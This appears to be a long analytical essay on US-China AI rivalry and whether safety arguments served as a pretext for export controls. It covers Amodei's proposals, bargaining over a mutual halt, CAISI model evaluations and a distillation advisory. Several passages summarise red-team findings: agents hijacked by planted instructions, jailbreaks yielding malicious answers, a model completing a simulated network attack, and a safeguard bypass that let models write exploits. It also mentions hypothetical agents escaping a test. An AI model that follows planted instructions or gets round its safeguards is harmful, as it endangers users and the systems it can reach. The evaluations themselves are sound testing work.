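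The May paper does not mention such limits. It describes two possible versions of 2028. In the one Anthropic prefers, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the gap is growing, American AI runs much of the world economy, and Chinese firms have few customers outside "a narrow group of autocracies". The lead gives democracies time to set rules and gives Washington leverage in talks with Beijing. This version includes no slowdown in AI development. The paper refers to a chance to "lock in a 12-24 month lead", which is almost exactly what Xin Qiang warned against in September. A Chinese reader who knew only the May paper would reasonably conclude that Anthropic wanted the United States to win. Four months later, Amodei proposed using part of the lead to work on safety.

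Anthropic also argues that whoever builds a dangerous ability first gets to use it first. According to its paper, if a Chinese laboratory had built a model as good at hacking as Mythos, the Communist Party could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure. That is a serious concern, but officials in Beijing have the same reason to fear an American lead. Hu Dingkun had complained that the National Security Agency was using Mythos for cyberattacks.

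Amodei's later statements focus more on the United States. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, set out principles for American legislation. These include a wait of 60 to 90 days to keep AI from improving itself too quickly, according to *Anthropic CEO：除非全球一起暂停AI研发，否则我们也不停* (Yang, 2026). One such wait would fit within even a three-month lead, but several in a row would not. On 6 December Amodei added that neither Anthropic nor the American industry should pause alone. He would support a global, verifiable pause, but thought one very unlikely, especially a long one. *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (Reuters, 2026) presented his position as a condition on China, although it is equally an offer to China.

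### What the September essay asks and what it would deny

The essay proposes four ways to keep AI technology from China. The United States should "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China" (quoted in Stan 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). It should also stop chip smuggling and Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad, and crack down on unauthorised distillation. AI companies should guard their models better against theft.

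Some of these measures need more justification than others. Any government may try to prevent theft and smuggling. Refusing to sell a product on the open market is a bigger step, and closing off foreign data centres would restrict a practice that was legal under American law when Anthropic published its May paper. The paper cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on restricted American chips in South-East Asia. They can do so because the law covers selling chips but not renting time on them remotely.

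The requests to China are more modest than the restrictions. Radio France Internationale, whose Chinese service translated this part of the essay at length, gives four levels of possible agreement, from the easiest to the hardest:

1. Both countries ban certain plainly dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. Amodei thinks this quite likely, because bioterrorism threatens everyone.
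2. Both test their models before release for serious risks in hacking, biology and loss of control, perhaps through a global standards body. Amodei thinks they could create such a body but would struggle to give it real power, since either side might secretly use untested models, for instance in its armed forces.
3. Both accept a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Amodei compares this to the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks of the Cold War, which capped missile numbers while leaving each side able to deter the other. He calls it difficult but not impossible.
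4. Both slow AI development greatly or pause it. Amodei favours proposing this but doubts it will happen soon, because a country that cheated could change the world balance of power.

He sets two conditions. First, each agreement must be either extremely easy to verify or so limited that cheating would not threaten the other side's survival. This condition treats the two countries alike, and he grants that China would have the same fear of being cheated. The second condition favors the United States and its allies, because any global slowdown should preserve their lead, especially in the near term.

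Amodei responds to the objection that the restrictions would discourage China from making an agreement by arguing that they make one more likely, because they give democracies more leverage. The bargaining example at the end of this section tests that claim.

### How accurate the Global Times summary was

Global Times correctly reported the restrictions and quoted the wish to widen America's lead. Its report of 14 September also fairly attributed to Amodei the view that a Chinese lead would pose a "grave danger" to the world. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes the original passage, in which Amodei says he agrees with Treasury Secretary Bessent on this. He argues that Chinese projects would run risks that American companies "are carefully preventing", and could dominate democracies militarily even if nothing went wrong.

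The commentary was less accurate about the order of events. It said the United States would first hold China back and only then negotiate, but Amodei writes that his steps "do not need to be taken strictly in order", and he wants to pursue a global slowdown alongside the one among democracies. The mistake is understandable because he also expects early agreements to be limited and wants the restrictions to work for three to five years, so the restrictions could affect China long before any significant agreement.

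The commentary was wrong to say that Amodei wanted to keep China out of global AI governance. His third step is coordination with authoritarian governments, and in his second level of agreement China and the United States would work through the same standards body. The accusation fits Anthropic's May paper better, because the company prefers a future in which "democracies set the rules and norms around AI". The company also supports talking to Chinese experts about safety in that paper, but Beijing would be discussing rules that others had largely written.

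Its remaining claim, that containment is the essay's "true purpose", is an inference about motive that readers cannot check against the text. The text presents a private citizen's recommendation. According to Stan, China's commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was seeking technological hegemony. That reading overstates a company chief executive's authority over American policy.

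### Separate jobs for governments and scientists

Some Western specialists would keep export controls separate from safety cooperation. Commerce officials would decide who may buy chips, while scientists, standards bodies and safety institutes would share knowledge about preventing accidents. This would not require China to accept the controls as fair or Washington to trust China with its best hardware. The tiered membership that Adan and colleagues suggested for the network of safety institutes follows this approach, since Chinese laboratories could join particular projects without seeing the most sensitive tests.

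The approach depends on finding safety knowledge that does not help anyone build stronger AI. Accident reports are a good candidate. If a laboratory reports that its agents escaped from a test and attacked another company, other developers learn what to guard against but very little about how to train a better model. Amodei similarly suggests at the end of his essay that, even without a treaty, sharing information about self-improving AI and misbehaving models could convince everyone that recklessness is against their own interests.

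Training methods are harder to share. A model that follows its developer's intentions more reliably is safer, but it is also a better product and a better military assistant. A government trying to slow China down may therefore want to withhold methods that improve this reliability, even though a badly controlled Chinese model could harm Americans. The decision depends on whether officials worry more about China's progress or about badly controlled Chinese models, and people who agree on the technical facts can still disagree about that.

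Separation also requires different people to handle cooperation and restriction, but so far they have often been the same. The Commerce Department blacklisted the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence a month after the academy appeared as a member of China's new safety association. Anthropic does safety research and also lobbies for export controls. Chhabra told the Senate that AI companies have a responsibility "to put America's national security first". A Chinese scientist might still want to read Anthropic's safety research, but could hardly regard the company as a neutral partner. Universities and independent testers are better placed to cooperate with Chinese scientists.

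In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026), a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, proposes going beyond scientific exchange to a pact with shared warning signs and brakes that each side can enforce, and thinks it could work without trust. For example, if a model showed an agreed dangerous ability, both governments would have to hold back similar models. This would let rivals cooperate while their other disputes continued, as long as each could see that the other was also holding back. But someone would have to check compliance, and a government that regards the other side's inspectors as spies will be reluctant to let them in.

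### Why others reject the combination

Alex Shultz, an American journalist, welcomes the outside evaluators in Amodei's plan but not the part about China. In *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, Shultz (2026) argues that the founder of a technology company should not make diplomatic recommendations, least of all ones that anger "the country that the United States most needs to work with" on catastrophic risk. Shultz also objects that Amodei implies, without evidence, that people in China do not care about losing control of AI.

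The second objection has some merit. Yao, Zeng and their colleagues have warned about loss of control for years. Anthropic's May paper is more careful than Amodei's essay because it acknowledges the growing concern among Chinese researchers and says only that this concern has not changed what laboratories do. Shultz is also right that American companies have not been "carefully preventing" these risks with much success. Amodei's own essay cites the Hugging Face attack as a reason to slow down.

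Stefan Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on AI and education, agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but worries about how China would react to the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. He cites a March 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that Chinese leaders who thought American companies were close to human-level AI might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort. From Beijing, a growing American lead could look "like a closing window". The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* similarly warns that Washington's winner-takes-all thinking raises the risk of a war, possibly over Taiwan. Nobody knows how likely this is, but Anthropic's paper leaves out the risk when it calls America's AI advantage "a powerful deterrent to aggression".

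Bauschard also accuses Amodei of warning that AI may obey nobody but then assuming, whenever he discusses China, that it will obey governments. This is not quite fair, because Amodei says that Chinese projects might lose control of their systems or, if they kept control, might use them to dominate others. A fairer complaint is that he does not apply the same reasoning to an American lead.

The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* criticises starting with a closed group of friendly states, because a biological weapon made with AI's help, or an AI that had escaped control, would threaten countries regardless of their alliances. The institute concludes that rules against worldwide dangers have to cover the whole world. This is hard to dispute as a final aim, but it doesn't settle whether a smaller group should begin first, and many international agreements have started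 with a few countries and grown.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, makes the strongest objection to Amodei's plan, because he shares Amodei's fears. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) believes that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower progress. The American lead is much shorter than that, and even the 24 months in Anthropic's most hopeful case would not be enough, so he considers an agreement with China necessary. He would have the United States pause research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. He would turn to slowing China down only if talks failed and Beijing seemed determined to race.

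So Lifland does not reject restrictions altogether, but he would reverse the order. Much of his disagreement with Amodei is about how long safety research will take. If it takes one or two years, a country with a big enough lead could do it alone, and China's cooperation would be helpful but not necessary. If it takes ten, any policy that made China less willing to agree would be very damaging, however much time it gained. Neither man can be confident of the answer, since nobody has yet made a superintelligent system safe. Lifland's plan also carries a risk, because if the United States paused and the talks failed, it would have lost some of its lead.

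### What a halt would offer the country behind

Lizzi Lee asked what cooperation would look like for a country that cannot get frontier computing power. The answer is fairly simple at Amodei's first two levels. A country doesn't need advanced chips to refuse to help terrorists make a pathogen, or to test whatever models it has. Scientific exchange of the kind described above also takes few resources. The question becomes difficult when the Americans ask China to slow down, because China would give up progress it badly wants.

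Suppose country A leads country B by twelve months and proposes that both halt. Let S be what B gains in safety and C what B loses by giving up further progress. Let G be the lead that B expects A to have if there is no agreement. Measure all three in months, and suppose that B minds each month of being behind equally. With a halt B ends up with S − C − 12, and without one it has −G. B is therefore better off accepting when

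S > C + 12 − G

| What B expects without an agreement | When B should accept |
|---|---|
| It catches up (G = 0) | S is greater than C + 12 |
| The gap stays the same (G = 12) | S is greater than C |
| The gap doubles (G = 24) | S is greater than C − 12 |

A trailing country that expects to catch up will agree to stay second only in return for a very large gain in safety. If it expects to fall further behind, it might agree even if it cared little about safety, because a halt would at least stop the gap from growing. This supports Amodei's claim about leverage, since the prospect of tighter restrictions makes refusing an agreement worse for the trailing country.

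But A's leverage comes from restrictions it can still add or remove. Suppose A restricts chips first, waits until its lead has grown to 24 months, and only then proposes a halt. If the gap would now stay at 24 months whether or not B accepts, B should accept only when S is greater than C, just as it would have at the start if it had expected the gap to stay the same. The restrictions have put B twelve months further behind, and probably made it angrier, without bringing A any closer to an agreement.

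Goldstein and Salib (2026) come close to this reasoning in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*. They argue that China will not accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten "throttling" to obtain a mutual deal. Their subtitle, "Trade Throttling for Pacing", presents restriction as something to give up in exchange for a slowdown. Amodei's four levels do not mention relaxing the chip controls in return for a slowdown. Without such an offer, China would face the restrictions whether or not it agreed to slow down, and the leverage he claims would be largely wasted.

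Export controls give China a reason to negotiate only if its leaders believe the controls will work. Anthropic argues in its paper that they do, citing an estimate that Huawei would produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and a Chinese executive who called the effect of getting American chips "huge, really huge". It says that those in China who call the controls futile are mostly officials and state media, who may hope to influence Washington. If that is right, Chinese leaders privately expect a large gap and have reason to negotiate, but if they believe what state media report, they expect to catch up and have little reason to stop.

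A could make its offer more acceptable by stopping at its present level and letting B catch up, after which both would halt. B would then give up only the progress beyond A's current models, and would no longer be second. This might add little risk, since A would already have experience with models that strong, although B would have to build its own with equal care. But A would lose its military advantage, and Amodei's condition that America keep its lead rules this out at first. As a compromise, A could let the gap shrink to six months, or limit the halt to half a year so that B did not have to accept second place permanently.

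Western governments could also offer China chips that it agreed to keep in known data centres under inspection. This would give China a concrete reason to cooperate and would make cheating easier to detect, because inspectors can count openly sold chips much more easily than they can find smuggled ones. But China might accept the chips, build up its industry and then expel the inspectors, so Western governments would want to deliver the chips in stages.

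Successful export controls could weaken Washington's interest in making any of these offers. If the controls put the United States two years ahead, Washington would have plenty to offer but would feel less need for an agreement. It would need one badly if the controls failed and China drew level, but by then it would have little to offer. Beijing can foresee both outcomes, so a promise to relax the controls later would be more credible if Washington made it before its lead grew and put the conditions in writing.

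## Whether safety arguments have driven the restrictions on China

If American officials have used warnings about frontier AI as a pretext for restricting China, those warnings should appear in their public explanations of the restrictions. Such explanations are good evidence of which pretexts a government has used, even though they reveal little about what it privately wants.

The table applies this check to six American measures, of which only the chip controls, the diffusion rule and the order to Anthropic limited exports. The others matter because Chinese critics can cite them as signs that Washington has merged AI safety with its rivalry with China.

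| Measure | Main official reason | Who pressed for it | Part played by frontier-risk arguments or a safety institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls, 7 October 2022 | Chinese military systems, weapons of mass destruction, human rights abuses | National security officials and a commission set up by Congress; some chip companies lobbied against | None in the official case. No safety institute existed |
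| National security memorandum on AI, 24 October 2024 | Keeping the American lead and making AI safe for government use | Biden's White House | Large. The US AI Safety Institute was to test frontier models, but the models were American |
| AI diffusion rule, 15 January 2025, dropped 13 May 2025 | Keeping chips and model weights from rivals who might use them for weapons, cyberattacks or surveillance | Biden's White House; Anthropic in favour, Nvidia against | Substantial. Misuse of frontier models was part of the case |
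| Conversion of the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI, 3 June 2025 | Innovation and national security | Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick | A safety institute gained the task of assessing "adversary" AI |
| Order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 to 30 June 2026 | Possible use by foreign military intelligence | Lutnick, after a warning from an American company | Central. The worry was the models' hacking ability |
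| Advisory on distillation, 8 September 2026 | American technological leadership, Chinese military and hacking strength | The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic | Minor |

### The chip controls of 2022

The Commerce Department announced the chip controls over a year before the Bletchley summit and nearly eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its stated reason was that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to build military systems, plan operations faster and commit human rights abuses. Three weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. Chinese critics can quote Sullivan as evidence that the United States aimed to stay ahead, but he did not justify that aim by the risk of AI escaping control.

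People who worried about AI safety could have caused the controls, but summits and safety institutes could not have, because they came later. Jason Matheny, who advised Biden's White House on technology and national security until a few months before the controls were announced, published a paper in 2007 on reducing the risk of human extinction. In 2019 he founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, with money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also funds much AI safety research. The centre's researchers went on to propose controls on chipmaking tools. Tarun Chhabra, who worked there before joining Biden's National Security Council, later testified to the Senate for Anthropic.

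This is the best evidence that concern about advanced AI contributed to the chip controls, but it isn't very strong. Matheny had also run the research agency of the American intelligence services, so he had conventional reasons to care about Chinese chips. Others reached the same view without any background in AI safety. In March 2021 a commission set up by Congress and chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, recommended staying at least two generations ahead of China in chipmaking. And if fear of AI did move some of the officials, safety was a private motive for controls they justified publicly by military danger, which is the reverse of what the pretext charge claims.

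The technology industry did not ask for the controls. Jacobin's *The New Cold War Is an Alibi for Tech Elites' Impunity* (2026) notes that Silicon Valley worried during Trump's first term about losing the Chinese market, and that some American chip companies lobbied "furiously" against Biden's rules. Commercial self-interest may explain what Anthropic has asked for since, but it cannot explain where the most important restriction came from.

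### The memorandum and the diffusion rule

Biden's October 2024 memorandum addressed both safety and competition. He made the US AI Safety Institute the government's main contact for companies willing to have their models tested, and asked it to test at least two frontier models within six months. The tests were to cover hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and the ability to act without supervision. He also told the intelligence agencies to treat foreign spying on American AI developers as a priority, and warned of losing ground to "strategic competitors".

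Chinese critics can fairly cite the memorandum to show that Washington saw its safety institute as part of a national strategy. But the institute was to test American companies' models, so its tests would have delayed or embarrassed those companies. The memorandum did not limit what any Chinese company could buy.

The diffusion rule followed twelve weeks later, in the last days of Biden's presidency. It let eighteen close partners buy advanced AI chips almost freely, limited how many most other countries could have, and continued to bar China and other countries under American arms embargoes from buying them. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's briefing, notes that the rule also extended export controls to model weights. These controls covered closed models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations and exempted models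 that anyone could download.

Concern about frontier risk was part of the reason for this rule. The White House argued that powerful AI in the wrong hands could help people develop weapons of mass destruction or carry out major cyberattacks. The 10²⁶ threshold came from Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which required companies training models above that size to report their safety tests to the government. A threshold chosen for safety reasons thus became the trigger for an export control. An official who thought a model might help make a weapon would want it tested at home and kept away from rivals, so using the threshold for both purposes need not have been underhand.

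Most of the new burden fell on countries in the middle group, such as India, Poland and Switzerland, since China was already barred from buying the best chips. The rule never took effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, Trump's Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. The department said the rule would have stifled innovation and insulted dozens of friendly countries by treating them as second-class.

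Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office but left the 2022 chip controls in force. If the controls had depended on safety arguments, they would probably have weakened when a president who rejected those arguments took office. They did weaken later, but for commercial reasons.

### From safety institute to standards centre

On 3 June 2025 the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that censorship and regulation had long gone on "under the guise of national security". Like the Chinese critics, he described security as a pretext, but he saw American innovators as the victims.

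Biden's officials set up the institute to find out whether AI models were dangerous. It published draft guidance to help developers find and reduce the risks of their models, according to NIST, the standards agency that houses it. As CAISI, it still tests models for dangerous abilities by agreement with their developers. But CAISI says it must now also assess "U.S. and adversary AI systems", the adoption of foreign AI, the state of international competition, and possible "malign foreign influence" through foreign models.

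Its first major report under the new mandate concerned DeepSeek. Trump's AI Action Plan had ordered evaluations of frontier Chinese models, and CAISI published this one on 30 September 2025. Its staff compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with three models from OpenAI and one from Anthropic on 19 sets of tests. Some of these were public, and CAISI had built others privately with universities and government agencies. The main findings were:

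- In software engineering and hacking, where the gap was widest, the best American model solved over 20 percent more tasks than the best DeepSeek model.
- One American model cost 35 percent less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance.
- AI agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow malicious instructions that a third party had planted in their work. In the simulations, these agents sent fraudulent emails and gave away passwords.
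- R1-0528 was also the model that answered 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick.
- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives.

Lutnick presented the report as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI had tested models from one Chinese company, so the results could not support a conclusion about foreign AI in general, which includes French and British models. The press release reads much more as promotion of American AI than as a safety warning.

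The findings deserve more respect, though they have weaknesses. The American software developer Eric Hartford called the report a political attack and pointed out that it had found no back doors or spyware in DeepSeek's models. The summary gives the risk of hijacking only as a ratio, so the actual rates could be 12 percent against 1 percent or 60 percent against 5 percent. Outsiders cannot repeat the private tests. Counting Communist Party narratives measures political bias, which is not a frontier risk, though customers may well want to know about it.

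The conditions of the test may also have favoured the American models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), about a later Chinese model, explains that CAISI downloads Chinese models and runs them on its own servers, but tests the safeguards of American models through the companies' services, with the usual filters switched on. It probably did the same in 2025, which would mean it compared a Chinese model without outside filters to American products with them. That is the right comparison for anyone deciding whether to download DeepSeek's model, but it may underrate the safeguards on the version DeepSeek offers to the public.

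The Chinese government does not seem to have replied prominently to the evaluation, which appeared on the eve of the National Day holiday. Chinese officials have responded much more sharply to accusations of distillation.

### What CAISI found later

CAISI's later reports are drier and often more favourable to Chinese developers. In November 2025 CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, was the most capable Chinese model at the time, and took it as a sign of "growing depth" in China's AI sector. In May, CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. It also found that V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven sets of tests, which reverses the earlier finding about cost.

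CAISI's estimate of eight months uses a method borrowed from school examinations. It treats the models as pupils and the tasks as exam questions, gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that

probability of success = σ(θ − δ)

where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 as ability overtakes difficulty. CAISI's statisticians then choose the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. On the resulting scale, 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds of solving a given task. V4 Pro came closest to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months before.

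DeepSeek's own figures implied a gap of only about two months. The two estimates differ largely because they use different tests, and DeepSeek's models did worse on some that the company did not report. CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results, which makes it harder to accuse it of picking tests that favored American companies.

CAISI's July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2 is even harder to describe as propaganda. CAISI called the model probably the most capable downloadable model in the world at its release. In testing, publicly known attacks never hijacked the model, and it refused most openly malicious hacking requests. But it never refused to build a working attack when testers framed the request as an ordinary technical task, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

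That same month CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models averaged 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not prevent it from trying. The testers concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone had given it a way in.

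A safety institute should run tests like the one on K3, because anyone who downloads a model can try to misuse it. Washington can also learn from the test how far ahead American companies are. The American models scored higher with some of their safeguards switched off, which means both that they lead and that they would be more dangerous in an attacker's hands. The scores therefore can't be used to determine whether the testers were more interested in safety or in competition.

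CAISI cannot ban a model or block an export, but others can use its findings to argue for restrictions, as Anthropic did with the 94 percent figure. The GLM-5.2 results suggest that this figure already described the best Chinese models poorly by that summer, although the American models still had stronger safeguards.

### Eighteen days without Fable and Mythos

The June 2026 order to Anthropic relied more on frontier risk than any other measure in the table did. According to Mayer Brown, public reports traced the order to an American company that had contacted senior officials. Researchers had found a way round the models' safeguards that let users make the models find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. On 12 June, Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreigner access, including its own foreign employees in the United States.

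Lutnick withdrew the order on 30 June after Anthropic had added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*. That is roughly what one would expect of a safety measure. If the order had been meant to preserve an American monopoly, better safeguards would have been no reason to restore foreign access.

China does appear in the legal reasoning. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Lutnick feared that military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia would use the models. One of the two legal powers he relied on concerns that risk. But Anthropic had barred Chinese-owned companies nine months earlier, so the order took away very little access that they were still entitled to. Mayer Brown considers it unprecedented to apply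 such a power to every foreigner in the world.

The evidence is mixed on whether officials chose the "trusted partners" by nationality. A second letter, on 26 June, let certain partners use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic described them as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, but their foreign employees could use the model too. This looks like a policy of protecting American power stations and banks first, rather than one directed at China in particular.

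The procedure gave foreigners little reason for confidence. Jeffrey Kessler, the export control chief, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) noted that the government had not published the order. Outsiders therefore had to rely on leaks and Anthropic's account to learn what the danger was.

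The precedent may matter more to China than the order did. Three times between 2009 and 2014, the Commerce Department advised companies that letting a foreigner use software remotely was not an export, but Lutnick's letter treated it as one. If courts accept that, the department could try a similar argument against Chinese companies that rent American chips in foreign data centres, which the law has so far allowed. A bill in Congress would grant the power explicitly. An emergency safety measure could therefore later help officials who want to restrict China for other reasons.

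### The advisory on distillation

The September 2026 advisory has much less to do with safety. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) describes the practice as "threatening U.S. technological leadership". The NSA's announcement, reprinted in Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*, added that better Chinese models would strengthen China's military and its ability to carry out cyberattacks. Cyberattacks are a frontier risk, but the agencies were worried about which country would have the ability to carry them out, and did not mention loss of control.

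American AI companies had pressed for action. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic accused Chinese companies of large-scale distillation early in the year. In April Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, made the same accusation in a memorandum. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the advisory refers to a White House memorandum on distillation, and presents the advisory as part of a wider campaign. Three security agencies had adopted the companies' complaint within about seven months.

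Kratsios did use one safety argument, warning that distilled models can lose the safeguards of the originals, according to RTTNews' *Concerns Raised Over AI Model Theft Campaigns Linked To China*. This is technically plausible, because a developer who collects only a model's useful answers does not copy its refusals. But if lost safeguards were the main concern, Washington would probably have pressed Chinese developers to restore them. It instead proposed sharing intelligence with American companies, improving detection and finding ways to hold foreigners accountable.

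The evidence in the advisory is detailed but contains mistakes. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled several American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. They list GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of that September, so either the dates or the list must be wrong. The agencies also count among Moonshot's targets a model that OpenAI gives away under a licence allowing people to build on it. These mistakes suggest haste, but they do not refute the main accusation, which concerns billions of fragments of text obtained through disguised accounts.

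The agencies wrote only that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, and SecureWorld found no direct evidence in the advisory that the government had directed the campaigns.

The Chinese embassy had called the April memorandum "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House claim that China is 'engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns'*. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reported that when the advisory appeared, an embassy spokesman described it as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. The foreign ministry was again milder. Its spokeswoman Mao Ning, quoted in China Daily's *China slams US allegations on AI distillation* (2026), denied the accusation and said the two countries should cooperate more on AI.

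The advisory has no legal force. It recommends that American companies watch for suspicious accounts, share what they learn and quietly give worse answers to suspected distillers. The Next Web expects sanctions to follow, and they would be easier to defend as a way to protect American business than as an AI safety measure.

### What the AI companies asked for

Anthropic has lobbied for restrictions on China more openly than any other leading developer. In April 2025 it asked the Commerce Department to keep the diffusion rule and tighten parts of it, and said smugglers had hidden chips in a fake pregnancy bump and among live lobsters. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips, accused it of telling "tall tales". OpenAI, which also wanted to keep advanced chips from China, had told the White House a month earlier that DeepSeek was "state-controlled".

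Safety is only one of Anthropic's arguments. In its May 2026 paper, Anthropic first discusses the danger that the Communist Party would use AI for repression, then China's armed forces. Its third argument is that a close race would lead companies to neglect safety. Here it adds that none of the thirteen leading Chinese laboratories had published tests of whether their models would help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and that several release models whose safeguards users can remove. A reader who thought loss of control impossible could accept the first two arguments and reach the same conclusion.

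The government often ignored this advice. It dropped the diffusion rule two weeks after Anthropic defended it. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell its powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. The following month, Amodei compared this to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. But the administration quickly took up the companies' complaint about distillation.

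These three decisions suggest that commercial interests influenced the administration more than safety did. Anthropic failed when its request would have closed a large market to American chipmakers, and succeeded when its request protected American AI companies. Three decisions are a small sample, and the companies may simply have had better evidence about distillation. Still, a government using fear of AI to hold China back would have been unlikely to let it buy H200 chips.

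Other people who fear advanced AI want less rivalry with China. The 2023 pause letter asked every laboratory to stop, and Eli Lifland would negotiate with Beijing before trying to slow China down. Anthropic has better access to officials than Lifland or the letter's signatories, so its views have probably had more influence on policy, but not everyone who worries about safety shares them.

Jacobin makes almost the opposite of the Chinese charge, arguing that the industry uses the supposed race with China to escape regulation at home, including safety rules. It cites an August 2026 essay in which Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called obstacles to new data centres a national security risk. Several events of recent years fit this argument, including House Speaker Mike Johnson's refusal to regulate for fear of losing to China.

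### Judging the three versions of the charge

The official explanations for the restrictions contradict the claim that safety warnings are a pretext for them. Officials justified the chip controls, by far the heaviest burden on Chinese AI, by citing military danger. They also said openly that they wanted to stay ahead, so they did not need safety as an excuse. Officials who cared little about the risks of frontier AI have also kept up the pressure on China. Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit in February 2025 that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety". In the summer of 2026, Treasury Secretary Bessent called a Chinese lead the greatest AI risk facing the United States, ahead of safety and unemployment.

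Bessent's remark comes from Hu Dingkun's commentary in Science and Technology Daily. The commentary reports that Bessent ranked anquan below competition with China, and then accuses Washington of limiting access to its models in the name of anquan. In English the first is clearly "safety", but the second could be "security". The charge that Washington uses national security as an excuse to protect its economic lead is different from the charge that it uses safety this way, and much more plausible. An intelligence agency's advisory about breaches of companies' terms of use is a fair example. Critics need other evidence to show that Washington has used the fear of runaway AI in the same way.

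The claim that officials exploit a sincere concern has better support. Lutnick took over an institute that scientists had joined to study dangerous models and used its findings to promote American products. Kratsios mentioned lost safeguards in a memorandum mainly about stolen technology, while serving an administration that had removed the word "safety" from the institute's name. These examples meet the test of citing safety against Chinese companies while neglecting it at home.

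The June 2026 order is the main evidence on the other side. Officials shut down an American company when they thought a frontier model had become dangerous. In the other cases, safety was an extra argument for something they already wanted. Safety arguments have been exploited, but this has added more to the rhetoric than to the restrictions.

Xiao (2026), in *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness*, comes close to this judgement, arguing that talk of safety has survived in Washington but is "increasingly fused with national security considerations". Xiao also worries about security narratives becoming "tools of exclusion". Xiao's account of a shift in focus from safety to rivalry is less convincing, because the chip controls came before most of the safety policy. It would be more accurate to say that the rivalry came first and later absorbed some of the safety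 institutions.

The export controls very probably do hold China back. CAISI found that the American frontier has tended to lead the Chinese one by about eight months, and Chinese executives blame a shortage of chips, though nobody has established how much of the gap the controls explain. Safety arguments have contributed only a small part of this effect. The 2022 chip controls would almost certainly exist without them. The diffusion rule never took effect, the order to Anthropic lasted 18 days and mostly affected people outside China, and the advisory restricts nobody by law. The effect of safety arguments would grow if Washington used Lutnick's theory of remote access to cut Chinese developers off from foreign data centres, or refused market access to models that failed CAISI's tests.

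## Whether suspicion has shaped China's participation

Safety arguments contributed little to the American restrictions, but Chinese officials may have believed otherwise and acted on that belief. The simplest sign of this would be absence from summits and talks. Officials could also attend and use the time to complain about export controls, steer the work towards bodies where China has more say, or refuse commitments that they think would hold China back. Attendance is easy to check, but these other actions are harder to trace to suspicion, because a government without such suspicions might do the same things to protect its economy or prestige.

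### From Bletchley to New Delhi

China signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, two weeks after the United States tightened its chip export controls. The declaration imposed no specific obligations, so China gave up little by signing it.

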